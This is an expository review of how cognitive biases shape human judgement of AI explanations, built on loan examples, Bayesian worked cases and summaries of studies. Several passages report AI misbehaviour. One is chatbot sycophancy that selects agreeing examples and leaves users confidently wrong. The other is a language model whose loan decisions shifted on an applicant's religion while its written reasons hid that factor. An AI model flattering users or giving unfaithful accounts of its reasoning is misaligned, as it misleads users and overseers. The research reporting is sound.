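# Confirmation Bias, the Peak-End Rule and Memory Errors in Human Judgement of AI Explanations

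## AI explanations, the people who judge them, and four sources of error

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. It is needed because many systems, especially neural networks, reach their outputs through so many small calculations that nobody can follow them by eye. In this field, an explanation is anything offered to show why the system gave its output, such as a chart, a shaded image or a sentence in English.

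Someone then has to decide whether to accept the output and the explanation. Psychologists have known for decades that people judge evidence partly by what they already believe, and that they remember some experiences in a series better than others. Both habits should also matter when the evidence comes from a machine, though studies have to measure how much.

### One refused loan, explained three ways

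Suppose a bank's system scores loan applications from 0 to 100 and refuses anything under 50. The average applicant scores 60. A self-employed applicant scores 35, and the bank wants to explain the refusal.

It could draw a chart that gives each item on the form a number showing how much it raised or lowered the score: existing debts −24, two missed payments −9, eight years in the same trade +8. Researchers call this feature attribution, and the two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the system's output for each and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP divides the gap between this applicant's score and the average among the items, so the numbers add up to that gap (here −24 − 9 + 8 = −25, which takes the average of 60 down to 35). In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) expect the methods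 to disagree sometimes about the same decision, even when both work as intended, because they rest on different assumptions.

The bank could also show the form with the influential words shaded, the most influential darkest. Such shading is often feature attribution again, made easier to read. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat this kind of heat-map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered. A tester can check the claim by deleting the darkest words and seeing whether the decision changes.

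Or the bank could send a written reason, such as that the applicant's debts are too high for their income. A person, a separate program or the language model that made the decision could write it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls a reason written by the model itself a self-explanation, and includes chain-of-thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Most people find a written reason easier to read than a chart, but it is less closely connected to the calculation. Herrewijnen and colleagues stress that the model produces its reason by the same process as the rest of its text. The model has no separate record of how it reached the decision.

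### Who judges, and what they are judging

A reviewer is any person who assesses an AI output or explanation. Reviewers include the refused applicant, who must decide whether to appeal, and the loan officer, who must follow or override the system. They also include paid raters, whom researchers usually recruit through crowdsourcing sites to score explanations on numbered scales. Researchers review their own methods when they look over a batch of charts and decide that the charts make sense. A reviewer's judgement also depends on expertise. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a lay reader while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning.

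Reviewers can easily confuse three questions. The first is whether the output is right, which here depends on whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. If the loan is refused, nobody finds out, so reviewers rely more on the explanation. The second is whether the explanation convinces the reviewer, which is called plausibility. The third is how accurately the explanation describes what the system computed, which is called faithfulness.

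Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation can measure only its plausibility, because a person who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need one. If they are right, a rater who gives the bank's letter six out of seven for "accurately reflects the system's reasoning" is actually reporting how convincing the letter was.

Better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat-map that shades random meaningful words when the system is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking maps and reject the silly ones, so they would make better decisions, even though every map would misdescribe the system.

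The remaining option is to test the system itself, for example by deleting the shaded words, but such tests also have problems. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model may give the same answer after a tester has removed every relevant word, or change its answer because a comma is missing. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, since the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question.

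### A convincing reason that leaves out the cause

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports a case close to the invented loan. The researchers had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. They created pairs of applications that differed in one attribute and looked for those in which the decision changed. With Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4, adding one sentence about the applicant's religion reversed one decision, although the finances were identical. Both answers discussed the same debt-to-income ratio. In the refusal it was an insurmountable concern, and in the approval the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. Neither answer gave religion as a factor.

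One flipped pair could be chance, since language models can give different answers to the same prompt. But over the 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the altered applications may have differed in more than religion, and they tried to filter these out.

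A reviewer who saw only one of the two answers would have little to object to, because a debt ratio is the kind of reason banks give. The omission becomes apparent when someone compares the two answers, which an ordinary applicant or loan officer never gets to do. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes the general point that reasoning text can describe valid steps to an answer that are not the steps the model took.

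An explanation can also mislead without containing a false statement. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. The model was 93.7% accurate, but predicting a pass for every candidate would have been 94.8% accurate. Eighty-three participants, in three groups, each judged eight candidates while seeing the model's predictions. One group saw little beyond the candidate's profile and the prediction. The second also saw accuracy statistics, and the third saw all of that plus charts of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates. All the information shown was correct, but almost none of it was relevant to how the model worked.

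People with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. Nobody in any group fully worked out what the model used. Overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI output, was also worse with the fullest display. Following the model accounted for 89.3% of that group's errors, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. With about 28 people per group, the sizes of these differences are only rough estimates, but trust and satisfaction ratings were also higher with the fullest display.

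### Four ways to misjudge the refusal

The loan officer in the self-employed applicant's case might already think that self-employed people make poor borrowers. This is a prior belief, meaning an opinion about the question held before seeing the system's output or explanation. If the belief is well founded, some lean towards it is correct, and a Bayesian calculation gives the right amount. Confirmation bias is leaning further than that by seeking, interpreting or remembering evidence in ways that favour what one already believes.

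In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychology, Nickerson (1998) stresses that the bias is unwitting. A lawyer who deliberately builds a one-sided case does not have it, and neither does an officer whom the bank has told to defend a refusal. The bias also does not require a personal stake. In a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in 1960, people learn that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule and test other triplets to discover it. Many guess "successive even numbers" and test only triplets that fit the guess. They hear "yes" every time, so they would not find out if the rule were "any numbers in increasing order".

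The officer takes this search route by opening the chart, finding the −24 for debt and closing it before reaching the +8 for eight years in the same trade. The officer can take the interpretation route without looking selectively, by treating income that varies from month to month as a sign of instability in a self-employed applicant but of a good bonus in an employee. The third route is memory. In experiments by Deanna Kuhn that Nickerson describes, people recalled evidence as fitting their theories better than it had, sometimes because they misremembered the evidence and sometimes the theory. The officer may likewise remember the self-employed borrowers who defaulted and forget those who paid. Nickerson's opening definition mentions only seeking and interpreting evidence, and he brings in memory through the experiments. The glossary entry *Confirmation bias* from FORRT, a research-training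 network, includes recall in its definition.

Belief bias is a narrower error, in which people judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true rather than by whether the argument supports it. Many people accept "All birds lay eggs; hens lay eggs; so hens are birds" until they replace hens with crocodiles. The officer who already agrees with the refusal can make the same mistake about the bank's letter, and call "debts too high for the income" a good reason without asking whether debts of that size predict default. The officer has looked at all the evidence and hidden nothing, but has judged the explanation by whether they agree with the output.

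The other two errors need time to pass. The peak-end rule is the tendency to judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its last moment rather than by its average. Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues developed it in the 1990s, largely from people's memories of pain. Suppose the officer reads ten explanations in a week and, scoring each on the spot, would give eight of them 7 out of 10, an absurd one in the middle 1, and a poor one at the end 3. The average is 6. The simplest version of the rule averages the peak and the end, which gives 2, and the officer tells the manager that the explanations are useless. The extra weight on the last moment is a recency effect, which can also occur without the extra weight on the peak. On its own, it would pull the verdict towards 3 and give the absurd case no special weight. Applying the rule to explanations involves some guesswork, since it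 isn't obvious what makes one explanation more "intense" than another.

Recall bias is a systematic gap between what people report from memory and what happened, or what they said at the time. A month after the refusal, the officer says "I had doubts about that one from the start", while the case notes read "agree, clear refusal". Nobody would know about this gap without the case notes. The term "recall bias" does not specify the cause, which could be confirmation bias in memory or a peak-end judgement of the whole month.

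### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is a different error, and probably the one people think of first when they worry about AI advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. An officer with this bias accepts the refusal because the system issued it, regardless of any earlier beliefs about self-employed borrowers.

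Automation bias and confirmation bias predict the same behaviour when the system's decision matches what the officer expected. Their predictions differ when the officer expected an approval and the system refuses. Automation bias would lead the officer to drop the earlier view, while confirmation bias would lead the officer to find fault with the explanation and override the decision. Researchers will therefore struggle to tell the two biases apart unless they ask people what they thought beforehand. How people use the explanation may also give a clue. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) distinguishes people who trust without verifying, and so feel little need for an explanation, from people who look only for explanations that confirm their expectations.

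Deference to an AI system and confirmation bias can overlap. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, study people checking the answers of AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. They point out that a reviewer may already assume that the system is very competent. Deference then looks like confirmation bias in favour of a belief about the machine. Reserving "prior belief" for beliefs about the question, here the applicant's creditworthiness, keeps the two separate, but this is partly a choice of terminology.

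Automation bias seems to be more common among some reviewers than others. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid crowd workers on tasks they had no stake in and no knowledge of. All four studies that did not find it used domain experts on tasks that fitted their work. The survey suggests that crowd workers have little incentive to check. That fits the pattern, but experts also know more, and a count of thirteen studies cannot show whether incentive or knowledge explains the difference.

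An obvious remedy for any of these errors is cross-checking, in which more than one reviewer assesses the same output, either separately or in discussion. How much it helps depends on whether the reviewers err in the same direction. If one officer scores the bank's letter too high after a good lunch and another scores it too low after a bad morning, their errors are noise, which varies from reviewer to reviewer and shrinks when the bank averages their separate scores. If both officers distrust the self-employed, they have a shared bias, an error in the same direction, which averaging does not reduce.

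### Where the lists of biases come from

Several reviews have catalogued the biases that might affect people who read AI explanations. In *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) covered twenty biases that might distort how people read if-then rules learned from data, such as "if the odour is foul and the veil is white, then the mushroom is poisonous". For each bias they summarised the psychological finding, reasoned about how it would affect someone reading the rules and proposed a remedy. Under confirmation bias, they expected an analyst with a hypothesis to pick out the rules that agree with it. They supported one remedy with an experiment in which instructions to consider both sides of a question cut the share of participants who reasoned one-sidedly from 50% to 27.5%, though these participants were not reading machine-learned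 rules. They describe their work as a transfer of results from psychology that empirical studies of machine learning still need to follow up.

In *BIASeD*, Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022) sorted another twenty biases into five stages, from encountering information to making a decision. They placed the peak-end rule under recall, with false memories. They propose using the rule to make hard tasks feel more worthwhile, or to leave people happier with less time on social media, but do not discuss its effect on judgements of explanations. They also say it is unclear whether, or how strongly, the biases in their list occur when people deal with AI systems.

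In *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making*, Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues (2022) narrowed 285 papers from the AI literature down to 37 and found four ways in which biases and explanations affect each other. Biases influence how researchers design explanations and can distort the user studies that evaluate them. Explanations can also weaken some biases and strengthen others. The distortion is a problem for the field because user studies are its main way of finding out whether an explanation helps.

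This is closer to evidence about AI than what the other two catalogues offer, but it is still uneven. According to a summary by Brand (2023), also titled *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making*, the review identified 53 biases, and when a paper did not name a bias, the reviewers chose one using outside taxonomies and general knowledge. Some entries are therefore labels that fit what users did, which is weaker evidence than an experiment designed to show that the bias caused the behaviour.

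## When favouring a familiar explanation is an error: the theory

A reviewer who trusts explanations that match what they already believe, and doubts the rest, may be sensible rather than biased. If a new thermometer gives a healthy person's temperature as 45°C, that person should doubt the thermometer. To distinguish bias from good sense, researchers need a standard for how much a piece of evidence should change someone's beliefs, and they usually use Bayes' rule.

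### What Bayes' rule permits

Bayes' rule is simplest when written in odds. The odds that a claim is true after new evidence are the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Someone who is 80% sure of a claim has odds of 4 to 1. Evidence that is three times more likely if the claim is true raises the odds to 12 to 1, or about 92%.

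Suppose a loan officer is 80% sure that an applicant will default, and the bank has just installed a scoring system of unknown quality. The system is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). After it predicts whether the applicant will default, how much should the officer trust it?

A good system agrees with the officer if the applicant is going to default and the system gets it right (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), or if the applicant is going to repay and the system gets it wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). It therefore agrees 74% of the time, while a useless system agrees half the time. So if the system agrees, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.50), or about 60%. If it disagrees, the chance falls to 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.50), or about 34%.

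So after a single verdict, the officer should trust an agreeing system nearly twice as much as a disagreeing one. A study finding that people rate explanations that match their views as more reliable does not by itself show bias, because perfect reasoners would do the same.

But the verdict should also change the officer's view of the applicant. A system of unknown quality is right 70% of the time on average, so agreement should multiply the officer's odds by 7/3, raising their confidence from 80% to 90%, and disagreement should divide the odds by 7/3, lowering it to 63%. An officer who marks the system down for disagreeing but stays at 80% has left out the update that counts against their own view.

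Disagreement should also change the officer's belief more than agreement does, so a small response to agreement is not a sign of stubbornness. Participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), who judged from images whether someone was over 21, exaggerated this difference. On average, their beliefs hardly changed when an AI recommendation matched a view they already held fairly firmly, and changed much more when it contradicted them. Ignoring agreement from a source of any value departs from Bayes' rule, but if anything in the opposite direction from confirmation bias. Experiments on how explanations change beliefs also need to compare what people did with what they should have done.

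Bayes' rule takes the officer's starting belief of 80% as given. An officer with a groundless suspicion of the self-employed could apply the rule correctly and still distrust every fair system. The rule only checks how people handle evidence, so someone has to examine separately where the starting belief came from.

### Misreading evidence, and counting a belief twice

Suppose the system disagrees with the officer, who correctly lowers the probability that the system is good from 50% to 34%. The officer then uses the 34% figure to weigh that same verdict, and ends up 70% sure of a default when the right answer is 63%. This is a mistake because it counts the officer's opinion of the applicant twice, once in marking the system down and again as the starting point for the estimate.

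The error is only seven points, but it always favours the existing belief. If the officer consults two separate new systems and one predicts default while the other predicts repayment, the verdicts cancel out and the officer should still be 80% sure of default. Double counting leaves them 86% or 88% sure, depending on which verdict came first. A colleague who started out 80% sure of repayment would also become more sure of it after seeing the same two verdicts.

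Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, describe the same error in a teacher marking an exam. The teacher may reasonably use what they know about a student to interpret an unclear answer, but it is a mistake to then treat the grade as fresh evidence of the student's ability. Likewise, an officer may reasonably use what they know about self-employed borrowers to interpret a vague reason such as "unstable income", but shouldn't then count that reason as further evidence that the self-employed are risky.

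Rabin and Schrag's mathematical model describes a cruder error, misreading contrary evidence as support. A person starts undecided between two hypotheses and receives a series of clues, each of which points to the truth with some fixed probability above one half. Once the person leans one way, they read every supporting clue correctly but misread some fraction of the contrary ones as supporting. They don't know they do this, and otherwise follow Bayes' rule.

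Suppose each clue is right 60% of the time, and a person misreads a quarter of the clues that contradict their current belief as supporting it. If they lean towards the false hypothesis, 40% of the clues will wrongly support it. They will also misread a quarter of the other 60%, which adds 15%. In total, they see support for the false hypothesis 55% of the time, so more evidence will tend to strengthen their belief in it. Some people in this position would get a run of contrary clues and switch, but others would approach certainty in the false hypothesis and never switch, however much evidence they saw. Misreading just over one contrary clue in six is enough for this to happen, but if clues were right 90% of the time, the person would have to misread more than four in nine.

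In the model, people are usually overconfident, because anyone who has held a view for a long time has probably misread some of the evidence against it. But someone who has only recently changed their mind is probably underconfident, because until then they were misreading evidence for their new view.

Rabin and Schrag cite an experiment by Darley and Gross (1983) as evidence that people misread evidence in this way. In it, 70 students estimated the reading level of a nine-year-old girl. Some saw her playing in a well-off suburb and others in a poor inner-city area. Students who saw only this gave average estimates of 4.29 and 3.90 school grades. The rest of each group also watched the same film of her answering questions with mixed success before giving their estimates, and their averages were further apart, at 4.67 and 3.71. In a better-known experiment, supporters and opponents of the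 death penalty disagreed more after reading the same studies. Those people may already have differed in how they read evidence, whereas Darley and Gross created the difference in belief themselves.

Polarisation does not conclusively prove bias. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites a line of research in which ideal Bayesian reasoners polarise too. The case for bias is stronger when researchers can show that someone took evidence to mean the opposite of what it meant. Such misreadings are easier to show when the evidence is clear, but they are also less likely to happen. Rabin and Schrag expect a teacher's prejudice to affect the marking of an ambiguous answer more than the marking of a multiple-choice test. An AI system's written explanation is probably more like the ambiguous answer.

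### Testing the cases that should fit

People can also go wrong earlier, when they choose what evidence to look for. The standard demonstration is the 2-4-6 puzzle, in which the hidden rule was "numbers in increasing order". Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, gave it to 29 psychology students. They wrote down a reason for each triple they tried and announced a rule when they felt highly confident.

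Only six students announced the correct rule the first time. They had tried eight triples on average, and tended to propose more that clashed with their stated reasons than agreed with them (an average ratio of 1.79). The 22 whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four triples on average, and their ratio was 0.24. Many of them had guessed "going up by two". In more than half of the cases, the next triple that students tried after being told they were wrong still fitted the rule that Wason had just rejected.

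Psychologists long took this as a plain case of confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987) disagreed in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They called the students' habit a positive test strategy, which means testing cases where you expect the answer "yes". Such a test can prove you wrong, because the answer may be "no". It fails to do so in Wason's puzzle only because he chose a true rule that includes every case covered by the usual guesses.

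If the true rule were narrower than the guess, only positive tests would be useful. Suppose the rule was "consecutive even numbers" and the guess was "going up by two". The triple 1-3-5 fits the guess but would get a "no", exposing the mistake. Triples that don't go up by two would always get a "no" too, but that is the expected answer, so they couldn't show that the guess was wrong.

In real life people seldom know which situation they are in, but Klayman and Ha show that positive testing is often the better bet when what they are looking for is rare. Suppose five of 100 past borrowers defaulted. The officer's rule of thumb also picks out five borrowers, three of whom defaulted, so it wrongly picked out two who repaid and missed two who defaulted. If the officer checks a borrower the rule picked out, the chance of finding a mistake is 2 in 5. If they check one it passed over, the chance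 is 2 in 95. The first check is therefore 19 times as likely to reveal a mistake.

If a hypothesis covers about as many cases as the thing it predicts, and that thing makes up a share *p* of all cases, positive tests find mistakes (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* times as often as negative tests. Positive tests therefore find mistakes more often whenever *p* is below one half.

This defence has limits. Klayman and Ha think that people use the strategy as a default and may keep using it where it doesn't work. The strategy also finds only one kind of mistake. An officer who checks only the borrowers picked out by the rule will never learn about the defaulters it missed. But the defence does mean that a reviewer who looks for cases where an explanation should hold is not necessarily protecting it. That depends on whether those cases could have shown the explanation to be wrong.

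Language models have a similar habit. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave versions of the puzzle to eleven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old. The models often proposed triples that fitted their current guess, and those that did so less tended to find more of the rules. Prompts borrowed from psychology, such as an instruction to try an opposite case, raised the share of rules found from 42% to 56% among the models that reason at length before answering.

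### When the AI picks the examples

A chatbot can also choose the evidence for the user, and chatbots tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyses how this would affect a user with no confirmation bias. This user follows Bayes' rule perfectly, and their only mistake is to assume that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample of the world.

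The user starts with some evidence, such as the sequence 2-4-6, and assigns a probability to each rule that could explain it. They tell the chatbot one guess, and the more they believe a rule, the more likely they are to name it. An impartial chatbot would ignore the guess and pick its next example at random from all those the true rule allows. Given enough examples, the user would converge on the true rule. A sycophantic chatbot instead picks at random from all the examples that fit the user's guess.

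Suppose a user guesses that the rule is "going up by two", the true rule is "all even", and the numbers run from 1 to 20. The chatbot offers 8-10-12, which fits both rules. Only 16 triples go up by two, while 1,000 are all even (counting every order and allowing repeats). A random draw is therefore about 62 times more likely to produce 8-10-12 if the narrow rule is true. A user who believes the draw was random is right to become much more confident in the narrow rule, and each further example like this has the same effect.

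Suppose 100 users each think "going up by two" is 70% likely and "all even" is 30% likely. About 70 will tell the chatbot the first rule and about 30 the second. The 70 then see only numbers that go up by two and become almost certain of the wrong rule, while the 30 see assorted even numbers and become almost certain of the right one. Everyone has become more certain, but average belief in the right rule is still 30%.

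Batista and Griffiths prove that, in general, users' average belief in each rule is the same after the chatbot's example as before it. Across all users, the chatbot gives examples in the proportions that their own beliefs predict, so the examples provide no information about the world. Averaging the users' verdicts would therefore only recover their average belief at the start.

To test this on people, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 online participants a version of the puzzle in which the rule was "all even". In each of three rounds, participants saw a triple instead of proposing one, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The first triple was always 2-4-6, and a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the others. There were five versions of the chatbot.

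| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random even triples, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Showed triples that fitted the rule but broke the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant, with no instructions about triples | 11.8% |
| Showed triples that fitted both the rule and the guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the task in its default manner | 5.9% |

The default chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm every guess, and the difference is within chance. Participants who saw random examples found the rule five times as often. Examples chosen to break the guess worked less well than random ones, perhaps because a triple like 2-8-14 still has equal steps and can lead to another narrow guess. Praise alone does not seem to have been the problem, since the flattering chatbot's users did no worse than the default chatbot's.

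Confidence moved in the opposite direction. Between the first and last rounds, it rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points when the triples contradicted the participant's guess and by 56.8 when they were random. The 56.8-point figure is less certain because 16.1% of participants in the random group never gave a final rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. But even if everyone missing from the random group had kept their original confidence, the average fall would still be about 48 points.

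The experiment supports the mechanism well, but it does not show that people are worse off with a chatbot than without one, because every group had a chatbot. It also removed a defence that people normally have, since participants could see only what the chatbot showed them and could not propose sequences of their own. "Going up by two" and "all even" only partly overlap, so a participant who proposed 1-3-5 would have been told "no" and learned that "going up by two" was not the rule.

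The rise in confidence may not be specific to sycophancy either. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed their opinions with chatbots of varying agreeableness, and their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. The rise did not differ significantly between the sycophantic chatbots and the objective one.

Chandra and colleagues simulated the effects of warning users about sycophancy and of stopping chatbots from stating falsehoods. Their artificial user is also a perfect Bayesian, who starts undecided and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. With an impartial chatbot, the user almost never became 99% sure of a falsehood. With a chatbot that always said whatever would please the user, this happened in half of the conversations. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic and restricting the chatbot to true facts each made this rarer,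 but neither prevented it entirely. The restricted chatbot could still mislead the user by choosing which facts to mention.

### Advice that flatters and still informs

The most reassuring evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much to invest in a fund, how much money to share with a stranger, or what someone's tax bill would be. The set came from an earlier study, so the researchers could not pick tasks to suit a result. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either straight away, after about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after the same time with a chatbot instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

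The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning, yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a chatbot, their decisions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22, or roughly a fifth. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although many of the individual estimates were too imprecise to be informative alone. People also became more accurate on tasks with a right answer. When Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% predicted that the two sides would move further apart, as they should have if users had taken what the chatbot said at face value.

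Sycophancy still had an effect. With the more flattering chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user, and the narrowing shrank to 0.03 standard deviations, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. But even this chatbot did not push people apart. The ordinary chatbot was more sycophantic than about three quarters of the 102 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann checked. They cite Batista and Griffiths among the sources of concern that AI gives users confirming feedback, and write that their own evidence "should assuage such worries".

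The paper explains the result with a small model. One user thinks the answer to a question is 60, and another thinks it is 40. The chatbot's estimate is 50, but it shifts its answer by 5 towards each user's view, telling the first 55 and the second 45. Users who are familiar with chatbots expect this shift and correct for it, so both work out that the chatbot's estimate is 50. If they give that estimate and their own equal weight, they end up at 55 and 45, which halves the gap between them.

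Naive users, who take the chatbot at its word, would end up at 57.5 and 42.5, still closer together than when they started, though by less. In this model, advice pushes people apart only if the shading they fail to expect is more than half the original gap between them. The data partly fit the model, since people who used AI less than once a week converged less. But Conlon and Schwardmann did not measure whether users subtracted the shading they expected.

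The two studies disagree less than it seems because they model different chatbots. Batista and Griffiths's chatbot only returns the user's guess in the form of examples, while Conlon and Schwardmann's has its own estimate and shifts it toward the user's view. Real chatbots do both, and the effect on a user should depend on how much independent information reaches them. In the decision experiment, convergence was greater when the chatbot stated more facts and raised a larger share of opposing considerations. Of the three measures of sycophancy, how flattering the chatbot sounded mattered least, which fits the puzzle experiment, where praise alone did no extra damage.

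Conlon and Schwardmann have the better evidence on whether a short consultation with a chatbot makes ordinary decisions worse, because they compared people who had a chatbot with people who had none, across many kinds of decision. But their main result is an average, so it could hold even if a few users talked themselves into near-certainty over a hundred rounds, the outcome Chandra and colleagues simulated. Conlon and Schwardmann also accept that sycophancy may do more harm on questions tied to people's identity, such as politics.

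## Experiments on how explanations change what people already believe

To find out whether an explanation has reinforced a belief, researchers need to know what people believed before they saw it. Most earlier experiments on AI explanations measured other things, usually whether people trusted the system or followed its advice. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) was an early study that measured the effect on beliefs directly, in two experiments. In one, lay people decided whether to lend money to strangers, and in the other, property experts priced flats. Participants were randomly assigned to see feature attributions or not, so differences between the groups are good evidence of what the explanations did.

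### Lending to strangers

For the first experiment, Bauer and colleagues recruited 607 people on the crowdsourcing site Prolific. In each round, a participant had 10 units of money and could keep them or lend them to a borrower. Lending returned 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise, so it earned more on average than keeping the money when the chance of repayment was above 50%. The borrowers were 50 real people who, in an earlier study, had committed to either repaying or keeping the money.

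Participants saw ten facts about each borrower, such as how agreeable, patient and competitive they were and whether they had older siblings. There were three stages:

1. Participants made ten lending decisions without help.
2. They made twenty decisions about new borrowers, with an AI system's prediction of whether each would repay. 306 people saw only the prediction. The other 301 also saw a LIME chart, with a green bar for each fact that counted towards repayment and a red bar for each that counted against it.
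3. They decided again about the ten borrowers from the first stage, in a new order and without the AI.

Nobody found out which borrowers had repaid until the end, so participants could learn only from the AI.

The researchers inferred people's beliefs from their decisions. They fitted a formula that gives each trait a weight, which is the change in the chance of lending when a borrower scores one standard deviation higher on that trait and the same on the others. At the start, the people who would later see charts were 8.5 percentage points more likely to lend for each additional standard deviation of agreeableness, and 3.5 points less likely for each additional standard deviation of competitiveness. If a weight was different in the third stage, the belief behind it had presumably changed. People's decisions may also change with practice, so the researchers subtracted the change in the group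 that saw only predictions.

The longest bars in the charts were for competitiveness, which counted against repayment, and patience, which counted towards it. Participants already weighed both traits in the same direction. The bars for agreeableness, the trait they relied on most, were close to zero. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz give the weights for each stage in their online appendix. The last column below shows the lasting change compared with the other group, along with its standard error, which measures how much the figure might vary by chance.

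| Trait | Before the charts | With the charts | After the charts | Lasting change compared with the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | −3.5 | −9.6 | −8.7 | −4.8 (1.9) |
| Patience | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 3.6 (1.5) |
| Agreeableness | 8.5 | 0.9 | 7.8 | −2.3 (1.6) |
| Openness | 2.9 | 1.3 | −0.1 | −3.1 (1.5) |

People almost stopped using agreeableness while the charts were on the screen, but went back to it once the charts were gone. The weight they gave to competitiveness stayed at more than double its old level, and the weight they gave to patience also increased. People who had seen only predictions showed no significant lasting change of this kind. Bauer and colleagues suggest that strengthening a belief takes less effort and causes less discomfort than rebuilding one, and they see a resemblance to confirmation bias.

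The resemblance is real, but simpler explanations could also account for the result. The two traits that gained weight had the longest bars as well as a message that matched what people already believed. A long red bar is easier to remember than a barely visible one, so people might have learned more about competitiveness than about agreeableness even without prior beliefs about either.

Openness also fits poorly with the confirmation-bias reading. The charts made it look unimportant too, and people did stop using it. Its lasting change (−3.1) is larger than that for agreeableness (−2.3), but with standard errors of about 1.5 the two are indistinguishable. Bauer and colleagues think that people with limited attention concentrated on the three traits that they considered most important or that the AI relied on most, and neglected the rest.

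In *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021), an earlier working paper on the same 607 people, participants chose three traits that they wanted to see about one more borrower, both before and after the AI stage. Among those who saw charts, the share choosing competitiveness rose from 56.5% to 74.2%, and the share choosing conscientiousness fell from 58.1% to 42.9%. The charts had made conscientiousness look unimportant, so many people seem to have given up the popular belief that it matters. But everyone had exactly three choices, so some traits had to become less popular when others became more popular, and participants did not give conscientiousness less weight in their lending decisions.

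Participants also seem to have learned from the charts mainly when they thought the AI was a good source, which is sensible. Among those who guessed that the AI was right at least 75% of the time, the weight on competitiveness grew by 9.1 points after the charts, compared with 0.4 points among the rest. Even the more trusting group did not significantly reduce its weight on agreeableness, though the estimate fell by 3.4 points, with a standard error of 2.1.

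### Why the charts lowered people's scores

The two groups began with similar accuracy, getting 60.3% and 60.7% of decisions right. With the AI's help, accuracy rose to 63.1% among people who saw only its predictions and fell to 57.5% among those who also saw charts. When they no longer had the AI's help, the figures were 62.7% and 56.5%. Following every prediction would have given an accuracy of 69.3%.

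Most of the harm in the second stage came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of them would repay, participants who saw charts still refused to lend in 46.5% of cases, compared with 21.2% for participants without charts. Judging by the accuracy figures for these cases, nearly all the borrowers in question repaid. The chart showed a long red bar next to a favourable prediction, and many participants followed the bar instead of the prediction. Participants had distrusted very competitive borrowers from the start, although such borrowers repaid almost as often as the others overall (77.4% against 79.8%).

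These scores should be interpreted with care because nearly four in five borrowers repaid. A person who lent to everyone would have done better than the AI, and anything that discouraged lending would tend to lower people's scores. The pool also contained only about 19 very competitive borrowers, so the effect of distrusting them on a person's score depended on how those 19 happened to behave. The AI had learned from data on 1,054 other people that competitiveness was a bad sign.

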